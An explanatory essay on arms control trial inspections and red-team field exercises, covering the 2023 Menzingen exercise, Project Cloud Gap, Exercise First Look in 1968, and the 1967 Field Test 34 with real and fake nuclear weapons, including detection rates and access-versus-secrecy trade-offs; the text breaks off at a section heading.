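# Trial inspections and red-team field exercises for arms control verification, and how to stage them for AI agreements

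## What a trial inspection is and why governments run them

A trial inspection is a rehearsal of a treaty inspection at a real site. Governments run trial inspections to test the procedures before they become binding. Some participants play the inspected state and others the inspectors, and in some exercises someone hides a violation for the inspectors to find. Governments have held these exercises since the 1960s for agreements on subjects including nuclear warheads, chemical weapons and nuclear tests.

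An arms control treaty obliges its parties to limit or give up something, and each party usually declares what it holds and where. The other parties check the declaration from outside, with satellites and other intelligence. The treaty may also let them inspect the site, and these visits are what trial inspections rehearse. Inspectors count, measure and photograph what they find and write a report, which officials at home weigh with everything else they know. Podvig (2023), in *Menzingen Verification Experiment*, an account of a Swiss exercise, observes that inspections "rarely, if ever, uncover direct violations". In most past cases of suspected or actual cheating, the most reliable sign was the inspected state's unwillingness to cooperate. Inspections also let an honest state show that it has kept its word.

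Even so, the inspectors need a fair chance of catching a cheat, or a clean report would mean little. How good that chance must be is a matter of judgment. In the preface to Krass's *Verification* (1985), Frank Blackaby wrote that total certainty is unobtainable and asked what scale of evasion would be militarily significant. In this field, evasion means an act by the host meant to make a violation look like compliance.

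Negotiators settle on paper how many hours' notice inspectors must give, which doors they may open, and which instruments they may carry. By trying these rules at home first, a government can learn whether inspectors would catch a cheater, what secrets it would lose as host, and whether the procedure works. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010) reports that all three were among the objectives of Field Test 34, a 1967 American test with real and fake nuclear weapons.

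The main reason to hold the first trials without foreign participants is to protect secrets. Citizens with security clearances can play foreign inspectors inside a real weapons plant, and whatever they learn stays in the country. Once foreigners take part, organizers may have to build an unclassified stand-in for the plant and fill it with invented secrets. Cliff and colleagues warn that the value of the results then depends heavily on how believable the stand-in is.

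Rehearsals also train people. The purposes of a large exercise in Kazakhstan in 2008 included training future inspectors and testing equipment and procedures, according to Arms Control Today. In August 2018, about 65 people at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah practiced for a "challenge" inspection, the U.S. Army reported in *Dugway exercise prepares us for chemical treaty challenge*. Under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state may request such an inspection at a site in another member state that it suspects. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies calls this right a key element of the treaty.

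### The players

The host team plays the inspected state. It escorts the inspectors, answers their questions and protects the site's secrets, including those unrelated to the treaty. *Despatch from the CTBT On-site Inspection in Arcania* (Johnson, 2008) is a first-hand account of a host team at work in the Kazakhstan exercise, which rehearsed an inspection under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The hosts played a fictional republic, Arcania. They objected to overflights, declared several areas restricted and complained about broken seals on the inspectors' equipment. Writing in the first week, Johnson could not tell whether Arcania was hiding a nuclear explosion or only protecting other secrets.

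The inspection team has only the rights granted in the treaty text. The red team plans and carries out the simulated cheating, and its members may belong to the host team or work independently of it.

The control team referees the exercise. It knows what the red team hid, keeps a record of it and enforces the rules. It also supplies the parts of the world that an exercise cannot reproduce. *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-20* (Sweeney 2013) describes a 2012 rehearsal for the test ban in which the control team fed in information about the inspectors and the inspected state, while the participants had "free play", meaning that they made their own decisions and acted on them. Some exercises have lacked a strong referee. *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* reports that players in a German laboratory departed from the agreed procedures on their own authority. Leesa Duckworth and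 her fellow evaluators advised the organizers to consider adding a "Controller" who could step in at once.

### One exercise from notice to debriefing

The Swiss exercise took place in March 2023 near Menzingen, in the canton of Zug. In its scenario, states had agreed to remove all nuclear weapons from storage sites at bases with nuclear-capable missiles or aircraft, and inspectors came to confirm that one such site held none. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) wrote a model inspection protocol, borrowing from the treaty on conventional forces in Europe and from New START, the US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear arms. The Swiss Armed Forces lent a disused air defense station with 32 hardened bunkers. Six people played the inspectors, six played the hosts, and six observed.

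On 6 March the inspectors gave notice by email. They named Lucerne as their point of entry but left out the site, because a host who knows the site early has more time to clear it. They designated Menzingen as the site at Lucerne railway station at eight in the morning on 8 March. The hosts drove them there, gave a safety briefing and handed over an updated site diagram, which divided the buildings into possible weapon stores, open to inspection, and "auxiliary" buildings.

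The inspectors split into two groups and walked the site to check the diagram. It omitted a barbecue area, a guard station and a shelter for twelve people. It also omitted a bunker that the hosts described as part of the launch control system and refused to open. The inspectors measured its door, took a picture with an instant camera and concluded that the bunker was identical to those on the diagram's list of possible weapon stores. The protocol did not let them investigate further that day, so they recorded a formal challenge, which a treaty commission would have taken up later.

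Next the inspectors named two bunkers to enter, and an hour and a half later the hosts supplied floor plans. Inside, the inspectors compared the rooms with the plans, looked for hidden spaces and had the hosts push in a tarpaulin to show that it covered no warhead. One inspector improvised by partly lifting a pallet with a closed container on it and judged the weight at under 100 kilograms, a strong sign that the container held no nuclear weapon.

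Much of this was scripted, including the inspectors' choice of two bunkers and the hosts' refusals. But the radiation measurements included a real test. The organizers had placed containers in four other bunkers. Two containers held radioactive material and two were empty, and the inspectors did not know which were which. They identified both radioactive containers but also flagged an empty one, where the neutron detector registered 45 counts against a threshold of 28. The count in that bunker fell to 1.5 after the organizers removed the sources, which strongly suggests that neutrons had leaked in from the source next door. A background reading inside the bunker without the container would have accounted for the leak, but the inspectors could not move the container and had taken their background reading outdoors.

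The inspection report therefore concluded that the team could not confirm the absence of nuclear weapons. All the participants discussed the report at a workshop the next day. Podvig concluded from the exercise that the protocol needed one large correction. It should drop the distinction between weapon stores and auxiliary buildings and give inspectors the right to enter any building on the site, with the hosts covering anything sensitive inside.

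### Four designs

Exercises come in four basic designs, and what a result can prove depends on which one the organizers chose.

In a tabletop game, the players sit in meeting rooms and the control team gives them the evidence. These games are cheap and expose gaps and ambiguities in the rules early. The organizers of the German exercise used them, along with dry runs, to draft and revise their procedures. However, a tabletop game cannot show whether inspectors would find the evidence themselves.

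A procedural walkthrough takes place at a real site, but everyone knows the steps in advance. In June 1988, shortly before Soviet inspectors were due at American missile sites under a new treaty on medium-range missiles, the US On-Site Inspection Agency held a dry run that went smoothly, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Holds a Dry Run for Soviet Inspection of Missile Facilities*.

In a trial inspection of a compliant site, hosts and inspectors have more freedom. They bargain over access and make their own mistakes, but the host has nothing illegal to hide. The joint exercise that Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) described to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty apparently worked this way. Norway played a nuclear-armed state taking a bomb apart, and British inspectors tracked the pieces. The two governments later noted several points at which the host might have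 considered diverting material, but they reported no attempt.

In a blind test, the red team hides a violation in some cases but not others, and the inspectors do not know which. The four containers at Menzingen amounted to a very small blind test inside a largely scripted exercise.

Many of the most famous exercises staged no violation, so they tested whether an inspection was practicable but not whether inspectors could detect cheating. They showed how long the steps took, where the two sides argued, whether the seals stuck to the walls, and whether the host felt its secrets were safe. Inspectors' high confidence after visiting an honest site does not show how well they would have done against a host that was cheating.

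### Scoring the inspectors

A blind test yields two numbers. The detection rate is the share of staged violations that the inspectors correctly identify. The false alarm rate is the share of honest cases that they wrongly call violations. Suppose a control team prepares 20 cases, 10 honest and 10 cheating, and the inspectors judge each one:

| | Inspectors call it a violation | Inspectors call it compliant |
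|---|---|---|
| 10 cheating cases | 8 caught | 2 missed |
| 10 honest cases | 3 wrongly accused | 7 correctly cleared |

The detection rate is 8 out of 10, or 80 percent, and the false alarm rate is 3 out of 10, or 30 percent. Judging a team requires both rates, because inspectors who reported cheating in all 20 cases would have a perfect detection rate and would be useless. Merging the two into one score doesn't help, because it hides which kind of error a team makes. The team in the table made 15 correct calls out of 20. A more cautious team that caught 5 cheats and cleared all 10 honest cases would also have made 15 correct calls, but it would have missed half the cheating. A government that fears a secret arsenal would prefer the first team, while one that expects to be inspected often and has nothing to hide might prefer the second.

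At Menzingen the inspectors detected both sources and raised a false alarm on one of the two containers without a source, but four containers are far too few to estimate either rate. The neutron measurements also show how changing a threshold can trade one kind of error for the other. The protocol counted a reading as an anomaly if it exceeded the background by four standard deviations, which set the threshold at 28. A threshold of 50 would have cleared the empty container and still flagged the one with the neutron source, which read 4,485 counts. But a host could then have passed the inspection by shielding a weapon enough to bring its reading down to 40.

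Real inspectors can also give a third answer, that they could not confirm compliance, as the Menzingen team did. A control team has to decide before the exercise whether that counts as an accusation, because deciding afterwards would let it make the same inspectors look competent or incompetent.

### Access against secrecy

A higher access level, meaning that inspectors may see, touch and measure more, helps them catch cheating but also exposes more secrets. In Field Test 34, both the share of correct calls and the number of exposed secrets rose with access. No access level fully satisfies both sides, and most disputes in these exercises are about how much to allow. An honest host with something to protect can also behave much like a guilty one. If obstruction is the best sign of a violation, as Podvig argues, then a host who refuses to open a door for innocent reasons makes itself look guilty.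 But if inspectors make allowance for such reasons, a cheating host can use them as an excuse. Arms controllers have developed several ways to ease this conflict.

Managed access means negotiated limits on what the inspectors see, so that the host can show compliance and keep unrelated secrets. The host may shroud equipment, assign escorts, mark off forbidden zones or let the inspectors pick a sample of rooms. In the exercise by Norway and the United Kingdom, the hosts supplied the inspectors' notepads and read the notes before releasing them. But any shroud could also hide what the inspectors are looking for.

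An information barrier is a device that measures a secret object and shows inspectors only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. The two countries' device records gamma radiation from a sealed container, compares it with the declared type of material, lights a green or red lamp, and deletes the data. Nobody sees anything but the lamp, so both sides must trust the device. The two countries designed it jointly for that reason.

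Chain of custody is an unbroken record, kept with seals, tags and cameras, that an item is the same one throughout. Once inspectors have established what a container holds, they can seal it and follow it from room to room without looking inside again. To stop the hosts from swapping seals, the British inspectors added glitter set in adhesive, photographed the random pattern and later compared it with new photographs. A gap in the record, such as a few minutes when a camera is down and a container is unsealed, can undo days of work.

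The main exercises, in order of date:

- **June–October 1967:** Field Test 34, at four American nuclear plants.
- **1968:** a search of southern England under Project Cloud Gap, the American program that had also included Field Test 34.
- **Late 1980s onward:** trial inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention.
- **September 2008:** the test-ban field exercise in Kazakhstan.
- **December 2008 and June 2009:** the two visits of the UK–Norway exercise. The UK-Norway Initiative (2012) later described a follow-up, held in 2010, on the effects of host security measures.
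- **April and September 2012:** test-ban rehearsals of single phases of an inspection.
- **3 November–9 December 2014:** a nearly complete test-ban inspection in Jordan, which the CTBTO, the test-ban organization, outlines in *Integrated Field Exercise 2014 (IFE14)*.
- **2019 and April 2022:** the two NuDiVe (Nuclear Disarmament Verification) exercises at Jülich, Germany.

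## Project Cloud Gap and the search of southern England in 1968

Project Cloud Gap was an American program of field tests for arms control inspection. The Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) ran it jointly until September 1967. Its most ambitious search was Exercise First Look, in the summer of 1968. American and British teams tried to check the size of the forces spread over about 2,000 square miles of southern England.

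### From study group to field tests

William Foster, the first director of ACDA, made inspection one of the agency's earliest research subjects after it was founded in 1961. He led the Inspection Study Group, whose members came from the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission, the CIA and the office of the president's science adviser. In its 1962 report, the group judged that existing technology could support an inspection system, but nobody knew how much inspection a given agreement would need to catch violations without costing more than the extra information was worth. The group wanted the government to take inspection equipment "off the shelf, into the field" and test it in conditions close to those of a real treaty. Officials could then work out the minimum rights of access that inspectors would need.

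The law required ACDA to use existing facilities for its research where it could. The Defense Department owned the bases, vehicles and aircraft that inspectors would have to count, and it had people and equipment to spare for tests. The two agencies therefore set up Cloud Gap together and co-chaired its steering committee. The Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP* gives 1963 as the founding year, but the organizers were already recruiting staff in the summer and fall of 1962. The first test began in October 1963.

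The project started with few staff and a very small budget, and it relied on the Defense Department for soldiers, equipment and sites. At first, the project chose its tests largely for practical reasons.

### Seven tests in four years

| Test | Dates | Place | Inspectors' task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-3 | October 1963–March 1964 | Fort Hood, Texas | Count armored vehicles while resident at the base |
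| CG-12 | April–May 1964 | Cities, airfields and an arbitrary border | Monitor a large, open military movement |
| CG-9A | September 1964–March 1965 | Four missile plants | Check missile production and shipments |
| CG-13 | Final reports in 1967 | Four tactical air bases and 12 other airfields | Check the size of air forces |
| FT-4 | May–June 1966 | Five Army installations | Check the size of ground forces through occasional visits |
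| FT-1A | January–May 1967 | Near Fort Huachuca, Arizona, and Mercury, Nevada | Look for signs of underground nuclear tests |
| FT-34 | June–October 1967 | Four nuclear plants | Judge whether real weapons were going to destruction |

Cloud Gap began with easy cases. At Fort Hood, teams of four were largely free to move around the base and count its armored vehicles. ACDA saw the test mainly as a way to gain experience, and the staff used what they learned to write a manual for resident inspectors. A month later, observers followed a large movement of men and supplies ahead of a major military exercise. They had seven ground posts, 41 reconnaissance flights and some help from light aircraft and helicopters. The weather and terrain were favorable, and the forces did not try to hide.

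The missile-plant test added staged evasion by the host. Inspectors at four major American plants tried to verify what each plant produced and shipped despite this evasion. Some procedures let them into the production areas, while others kept them at the plant's perimeter or outside the shipping and receiving buildings. Inspections ranged from continuous to monthly, with 1 to 7 members on production teams and 6 to 14 on shipment teams. The organizers wanted to know how little access inspectors needed and how much a plant's own declarations helped.

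Later tests came closer to searching an area. At the Army installations, the organizers tried ground teams, air teams and combinations of the two, first at a single installation and then at several others under more realistic conditions. The air force test covered 12 airfields besides the four main bases, because tactical aircraft could operate from those fields too. A state exceeding a limit on aircraft could park the surplus at one of them.

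ACDA considered these tests of force limits the first to measure inspection techniques quantitatively. It classified most of the final reports as confidential. It also used the work to develop VISTA, a computer simulation meant to predict results under conditions that nobody had tested in the field. The staff planned to compare the simulation with the field results before relying on it elsewhere.

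### Did a helicopter crash end the program?

ACDA attributed the end of Cloud Gap as a joint program to Congress. In acting on the defense appropriations bill for fiscal 1968, Congress required the Defense Department to withdraw, and its agreement with ACDA ended on 13 September 1967. The project became the Field Operations Division of ACDA's Weapons Evaluation and Control Bureau. From then on, ACDA had to reimburse the department for all its support, including the pay of the military personnel it lent. According to a different, widely repeated story, Cloud Gap ended after a helicopter crashed during a mock inspection and killed several team members.

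The tests continued under the new name. Field Operations took responsibility for the final report on Field Test 34, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA)'s *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). ACDA's *Annual Report to Congress* (1970) describes further work in 1969. That September, ACDA used an underground nuclear explosion to study what traces inspectors might find at the surface. Field Operations also tested a cable for carrying data from unattended instruments, to make sure a host could not feed in false readings without leaving evidence.

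The story may still be based on a real crash. Aircraft Archaeology, a website about aircraft wrecks, documents an Army UH-1D helicopter that crashed in the Santa Rita Mountains, south of Tucson, on 26 April 1967. ACDA was then searching the same part of Arizona, partly from the air, for signs of underground nuclear tests. The date and place fit the story, but the website mentions neither the helicopter's mission nor any deaths, so the connection is a guess. Even if it is correct, the crash happened two months before Field Test 34 began and the year before First Look.

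### What an area search tests

In an area search, inspectors are given a region instead of an address. They have to find the relevant sites, identify what is there, count it and compare the total with what the treaty allows. The inspectors at Menzingen could skip the first step because they knew which site they were visiting and had a diagram of its bunkers. A trial at a known site can measure how well inspectors recognize a violation, but not whether they would have found the right site themselves. Similarly, a trial at a known data center would not show whether inspectors could find undeclared ones.

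An invented example shows how much the first step matters. Suppose inspectors closely examine 40 percent of an area and recognize a hidden battalion 80 percent of the time when they look at its hiding place. If the host chooses the hiding place at random, the chance of detection is 32 percent (0.4 × 0.8). Perfect recognition would raise it only to 40 percent, while examining twice as much ground would raise it to 64 percent. A trial at a known site would measure only the recognition rate.

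Larger violations are easier to find. If the host hides forces in five places and the inspectors have an independent 32 percent chance of finding each, their chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.68⁵, or about 85 percent. All these figures are lower against real hosts, who do not choose hiding places at random but can learn the inspectors' habits and hide things where inspectors seldom go.

Limits on forces are also harder to check than bans. One confirmed sighting of a banned weapon proves a violation, but if a treaty allows 1,000 tanks, inspectors have to show that the total exceeds 1,000, because an illegal tank looks exactly like a legal one. A team whose counts are typically off by 15 percent could not reliably tell 1,000 tanks from 1,100. Tanks also move, so a team may count one twice or miss one that drives into an area it has already searched.

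Detailed declarations help with this. If the host must declare where its tanks are, a tank found anywhere else is evidence of a violation, even if the inspectors do not know how many tanks there are in total. The Inspection Study Group wanted declarations to give place names, geographic coordinates and every designation in use for each type of equipment. It complained that the Soviet Union's past declarations had used special designations that nobody could compare with those in general use.

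The group's plan divided a country into zones, and the inspectors would choose one to search as a sample of the whole. The group also worried that once the inspectors announced their choice, the host could drive illegal weapons out of the zone before they arrived. Preventing this took by far the most inspectors. The group found it impractical to guard every zone boundary, so it proposed to guard only the boundary of the chosen one. A ban on outbound traffic for a few hours, checked from the air, would give the inspectors time to arrive. The whole team would then seal the zone before starting the search.

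Aircraft can make the search more manageable. They cover more ground than inspectors on site and can show them where to look, as Banner, Young and Hall (1990) point out in *Aerial Reconnaissance for Verification of Arms Limitation Agreements*. The American discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 followed this pattern. In August, a photograph from a U-2 spy plane showed air defense missiles near San Cristobal, arranged in the same trapezoid that Soviet forces used at home to protect ballistic missile sites. On 14 October, another U-2 photographed equipment for medium-range ballistic missiles being installed.

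Banner and colleagues also describe a case in which aircraft and ground inspectors worked together. After the 1973 war between Egypt and Israel, American aircraft photographed the zones in Sinai where the two sides had agreed to limit their forces. Under a second agreement in 1975, United Nations observers on the ground gained equal access to the photographs, and their reports are said to have become much more accurate. The result is encouraging, but the observers were monitoring a real agreement, so no control team knew the true number of soldiers and weapons, as one can in a field test.

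### Exercise First Look

Lord Chalfont, a Foreign Office minister, announced the British exercise in the House of Lords on 19 April 1967 (Hansard, 1967). The exercise, which ACDA called Field Test 15, would be Cloud Gap's first test outside the United States. Britain had kept a liaison officer with the program since 1965. The scenario assumed an international agreement that limited non-nuclear ground and air forces. Chalfont said it had no connection with any current proposal. British forces normally stationed in the area would play the host team, and the inspection teams would act as an international inspectorate.

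*Eagle eyes look for illegal arms* (Horeb, 1968), an article in the American military newspaper Stars and Stripes, is the best public description of the exercise in progress. About 30,000 British troops were in the search area, which included Salisbury Plain and was equivalent to a square 45 miles on a side. The inspectors traveled in crews of two, an American with a camera and recording equipment and a British driver. The exercise had its headquarters at the Greenham Common air station, near Newbury. The press and parliamentary accounts do not give the treaty's numerical limits, the number of aircraft and vehicles in the area or the total number of inspectors.

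The organizers compared complete inspection systems, each of which combined several methods and inspected the whole area independently. The methods included observers inside and outside military sites, aerial reconnaissance and unattended sensors. Keeping the systems apart let the organizers measure each one's performance. If the teams had pooled their sightings, a good total might have hidden a method that contributed nothing. The comparison would be fair only if each system faced a similar task, and the task could change as the 30,000 troops moved during the summer.

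Ministers later gave the dates as June to September (Hansard, 1968). Horeb, writing on 10 August, counted seven weeks of testing so far and expected it to continue until 20 September, about 13 weeks in total. Chalfont had predicted six months. A catalogue entry for the final report, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Exercise First Look* (1969), gives March to October. The longer periods probably include preparation and closing down.

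#### The plan to cheat

Evasion was part of the plan from the beginning. In the Lords debate, Viscount St. Davids worried that unkind people might accuse one side of trying to conceal the weapons that the other was trying to reveal. Chalfont replied that this was "the whole object of the exercise". He wanted to show skeptics that cheating on a disarmament agreement was extremely difficult, and according to Hansard he added, "We can find that out only if someone tries to cheat". He could not yet say whether the hosts' deceptions would include the illegal introduction of nuclear weapons, because the two governments were still settling the details.

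Chalfont was right that the exercise needed a cheating host, but he had already decided what it should demonstrate. A surplus battalion that the inspectors missed would have been at least as informative as one they found. Neither the ministers' answers nor Horeb's article reports what the hosts hid, how, or whether anyone found it. The public evidence therefore shows that the organizers intended to test evasion, but not how often inspectors detected it.

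#### What the organizers reported

Horeb reported one early conclusion from a representative of the exercise, who told him that small crews with cameras, binoculars, tape recorders and infrared detectors could check compliance, with analysts to interpret what they brought back. The representative said this did not require large numbers of people or a lot of obtrusive equipment.

This is useful evidence about staffing but weak evidence about accuracy, because the representative spoke about halfway through the tests and gave no figures in the article. Large bodies of troops on summer training are also fairly easy to see, but it is difficult to establish that they exceed the treaty limit. In October, after the exercise had ended, the minister Fred Mulley told Parliament that analysis was still under way and it was "too soon to draw conclusions", according to Hansard.

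Chalfont had also hoped that the exercise would interest the Soviet Union in international inspection. Representatives of 12 NATO countries had just finished a three-day visit when Horeb wrote, and the organizers had invited members of the 18-nation disarmament conference in Geneva to come the following week. Of the conference's five Eastern bloc members, only Czechoslovakia had formally accepted. Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia later that month. The exercise's diplomatic purpose gave the organizers a reason to show visitors a system that worked, but a fair test had to allow the inspectors to fail.

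In November 1968 an MP asked the government to publish the findings. Mulley answered that the government would want to make them widely known but had not yet decided how (Hansard, 1968). ACDA's report is dated January 1969. The parliamentary and press accounts do not give detection or false alarm rates, or show which inspection system did best.

The results reached military planners. NATO was then studying "mutual and balanced force reductions", cuts by both NATO and the Warsaw Pact in central Europe, and its ministers wanted any cuts to be adequately verified. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told Congress that First Look and related research had been useful in those studies. Planners could have learned a lot about costs, staffing and equipment from the exercise even if the inspectors had missed many of the hidden forces.

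## The 1967 test with real and fake nuclear weapons

Field Test 34 has the fullest public record of any Cloud Gap test, and its design came close to a controlled experiment. In 1967, American officers playing foreign inspectors examined 40 real nuclear weapons and 32 fakes on their way to destruction and judged which were which. The organizers knew which were real, varied how much the inspectors could see, and counted the secrets the inspections revealed. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recorded the inspectors' scores in its final report.

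### The offer behind the test

In September 1965 Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each destroy a substantial number of nuclear weapons and demonstrate that they had done so. The United States would then transfer 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses, and the Soviet Union 40,000. American diplomats had been proposing similar transfers since 1960. Goldberg added the destruction of weapons to answer a Soviet complaint that merely transferring material was "not disarmament".

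The transfer was part of a larger plan that included a halt to all production of fissile material for weapons, according to an American policy summary published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. Fissile material is the uranium and plutonium that fuel a nuclear explosion. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, Moscow rejected such a halt in the 1960s because it feared that its stockpile lagged behind the American one. After the test, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Defense Secretary Clark Clifford that they would not oppose a demonstrated destruction of weapons if it did not compromise the design of American weapons. A workable procedure therefore had to convince Soviet inspectors while revealing almost nothing to them about the weapons.

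The planners' basic plan tried to do both by keeping the inspectors out of the room during disassembly. The inspectors would first tour the empty disassembly building to check that no nuclear material was already stored there. They would then look over a batch of weapons, still in their outer casings, and wait outside a fence while the host's workers took the weapons apart. The explosives would be burned, the ordinary parts melted or buried, and the uranium and plutonium weighed and analyzed. Afterward, the inspectors would tour the building again to check that nothing had been left behind.

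Inspectors would not see any weapon opened, so they had to judge by what went in and what came out. A host could cheat by sending in fakes, keeping its real weapons and supplying the uranium from elsewhere, or by handing over less uranium than it claimed. The organizers staged both kinds of cheating.

### Four plants and 72 weapons

No American plant carried out every step of retiring a weapon, so the test used four Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) plants. Pantex, in Texas, took the weapons apart and burned the explosives. Rocky Flats, in Colorado, handled the plutonium, and the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, handled the uranium. Paducah, in Kentucky, disposed of most of the other parts. Normal production continued at all four, behind curtains and plastic sheeting.

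The Defense Department supplied 26 inspectors. All but one were serving officers, and all had some background in nuclear weapons or chemistry. After ten days of training they formed two groups of 13, each with a chief inspector, two teams of two and two teams of four. The second group started four weeks after the first and followed the same program. Other officers at each plant served as the control team, which escorted the inspectors, recorded the true facts and coordinated the evasion. Plant employees served as the red team and carried out the evasion.

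The organizers assembled four identical batches of 18 items, and each group of inspectors saw two of them. A batch held 10 real weapons of five types, all due for retirement, and 8 fakes of four types. Workers had built the fakes from training weapons and conventional munitions and put some fissile material into each. They spray-painted everything in random colors, partly to hide handling marks that might have revealed which weapons were real, as Cliff and colleagues note.

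Inspectors worked at four access levels. At level 1 they could examine, measure and weigh the outside of a weapon, with its markings and access doors taped over. At level 2 they could also look through the open doors and use Geiger counters. Level 3 added cameras and better radiation detectors that could identify the radioactive materials inside. Level 4 added X-ray pictures. The designers built one type of fake to fail at level 2, another at level 3 and another at level 4. They expected the fourth type, a modified training warhead for an anti-aircraft missile, to pass every time.

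Inspectors had to call a weapon real unless they could give evidence that it was fake. This rule suits a treaty, since a false accusation could set off a crisis. But it affects how to read the scores, because 10 of every 18 items were real weapons, and a team that called everything real without looking would be right 56 percent of the time.

### Telling real weapons from fakes

| Access level | Fakes called fake | Designers' expectation for fakes | Real weapons called real | All calls correct |
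|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: outside only | 3% | 0% | 85% | 48% |
| 2: open doors, Geiger counters | 40% | 25% | 90% | 68% |
| 3: cameras, better detectors | 53% | 50% | 92% | 75% |
| 4: X-rays | 62% | 75% | 95% | 80% |

At level 1 the inspectors scored 48 percent, which was worse than they would have done by calling every item real without inspecting any. They caught almost none of the fakes, as the designers had intended, and lowered their score further by calling some real weapons fake. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that many of the calls at this level were guesses, and that some inspectors had reasons that might justify suspicion but did not amount to proof.

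The percentages all fit 72 calls at each access level, 40 on real weapons and 32 on fakes. (The final report counts 720 calls in all, and the rest may be provisional ones that teams made before reaching their assigned level.) On this reconstruction, inspectors at level 1 called only seven weapons fake, and six of those were real. The fakes did not necessarily look more genuine than the real weapons, because seven weapons picked at random would include at most one fake about one time in ten.

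At level 4 the inspectors called 22 weapons fake and were right about 20. They passed 50 as real, but 12 of those were fakes. At level 1 they had passed 65, of which 31 were fakes. An accusation after an X-ray inspection was therefore strong evidence of cheating, but passing a weapon as real still left a lot of doubt. These proportions depend on how many of the weapons are fake. If a host presented one fake among a hundred real weapons, even a 5 percent false alarm rate would produce about five false accusations.

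#### Did the fakes perform as designed?

The designers predicted the overall pattern well. They expected inspectors to catch half the fakes at level 3, and inspectors caught 53 percent. Inspectors did better than expected at level 2 and worse at level 4. The level 4 result is uncertain because, even if all 32 calls were independent, 20 correct calls would be compatible with a true detection rate of about 45 to 77 percent, which includes the 75 percent the designers predicted.

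The calls were not independent, which widens the range further. Each type of fake apparently appeared twice in a batch, and a team that saw through one copy would probably see through the other. The same team also inspected an identical batch some weeks later. The clearest result is the rise from 1 of 32 fakes caught at level 1 to 13 of 32 at level 2. The differences between levels 2, 3 and 4 are small enough that chance could explain much of them.

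Practice may also explain part of the improvement. Teams inspected at lower access levels first, so they knew the weapons better by the time they reached higher levels. In the first group, the average time per weapon fell from 26 minutes for the first batch to 16 for the second. To separate the effect of practice from that of access, the organizers would have needed some teams to start at level 4.

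The best team made 17 correct calls out of 18, and the worst made 7. If each batch contained two copies of the "undetectable" fake, the best team must have identified at least one of them as fake, since it made only one mistake.

The final report treats team size as unimportant. The overall scores support that, at 63 percent for pairs and 73 percent for teams of four, with no steady pattern across the levels. At level 3, though, the teams of four caught 75 percent of the fakes and the pairs only 31 percent. At level 4, both caught 62 percent. With only four teams of each size, the test was too small to show whether two extra people help.

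#### Would better inspectors have done better?

After the field test, the organizers gave the same problem to specialists from the AEC's laboratories, in five teams of three. The specialists worked on paper, from a booklet describing what inspectors could learn about each weapon at each level. When they had to rely on the field data alone, they called every weapon real at level 1 and scored exactly 56 percent. They evidently followed the rule about evidence more strictly than the officers had.

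At level 4 the specialists recognized 58 percent of the fakes and 96 percent of the real weapons, almost the same rates as the officers. At levels 2 and 3 they caught fewer fakes than the officers but hardly ever mistook a real weapon for a fake. Their results suggest that the officers' main difficulty was a lack of evidence, which more expertise would not have made up for.

The booklet also described a fifth level, not tried in the plants, in which inspectors would watch the whole disassembly, measure the nuclear parts and take samples. At this level the specialists judged every case correctly. Some still put their confidence at only 99 percent, because a flaw too small to notice could keep a weapon from reaching its full power.

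The officers knew American weapons, and their training had included a refresher on American designs, so a Soviet team without that knowledge might have scored lower at the same access level. The organizers considered disguising the weapons thoroughly enough to make this knowledge of little use, but rejected the idea as too expensive and time-consuming and used paint as a cheap substitute. The hosts also made no deliberate attempt to harass or delay the inspectors, though a real host might.

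The inspectors also judged all four plants to be believable weapons facilities. They were right, but this shows little because the organizers had not prepared a sham plant for comparison.

### Cheating in the laboratory

The other half of the experiment concerned the uranium and plutonium that came out of the weapons. Inspectors had to confirm how pure the material was and how much of the uranium was uranium-235, the form that weapons need. They did this in the host's laboratories with the host's instruments. Plant employees altered samples, switched materials and tampered with instruments. In the uranium tests, they tried to make the host appear to be giving up about 2 percent more than it was.

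Two special exercises took place at Oak Ridge in addition to the main test. In one, officers from both groups formed new teams of two, some skilled in chemistry and some not. In the other, three professional scientists from the plant's contractor, whose specialties together covered all the test's main methods of analysis, repeated the work.

| Laboratory exercise | Steps of analysis with cheating | Cheating detected |
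|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, main test | 48 | 3 |
| Uranium, main test | 32 | 0 |
| Uranium, special exercise, first group of officers | 47 | 3 |
| Uranium, special exercise, second group of officers | 48 | 1 |
| Uranium, professional scientists | 12 | 0 |
| **Total** | **187** | **7** |

The inspectors detected 7 of 187 evasions, or 4 percent. At least four of the seven detections resulted from failures on the host's side. One team made three of them because a doctored instrument malfunctioned and gave a reading that did not match what the inspectors could see in their samples. The fourth came when a technician mentioned a change to an instrument within the inspectors' hearing, without realizing what the remark revealed. The control team had the instrument repaired and briefed the technicians better, and neither trick failed again. In the plutonium laboratory, inspectors twice noticed a switch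 of materials and once correctly inferred that someone had added impurities.

The scientists spent longer on each sample than the officers did, 177 minutes compared with 154, partly because they stopped to list ways a host might cheat. They still missed all 12 evasions. Twelve attempts are too few to show that the scientists were worse than the officers, but their expertise clearly gave them no great advantage.

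Letting inspectors operate the instruments did not help either. In the officers' special exercise, half the teams did the analysis themselves and half watched technicians do it, and all four detections came from teams that watched. A doctored instrument gives the same false reading whoever operates it. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency therefore recommended that inspectors have complete control of the equipment, in their own laboratory or by taking the samples home.

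At a review after the exercises, specialists estimated that a host in control of the laboratory could overstate the uranium-235 by about 5 percent before skilled analysts would probably notice. A 5 percent overstatement on the 40,000 kilograms in the American proposal would have let the Soviet Union keep about 1,900 kilograms.

#### Is a 4 percent detection rate a deterrent?

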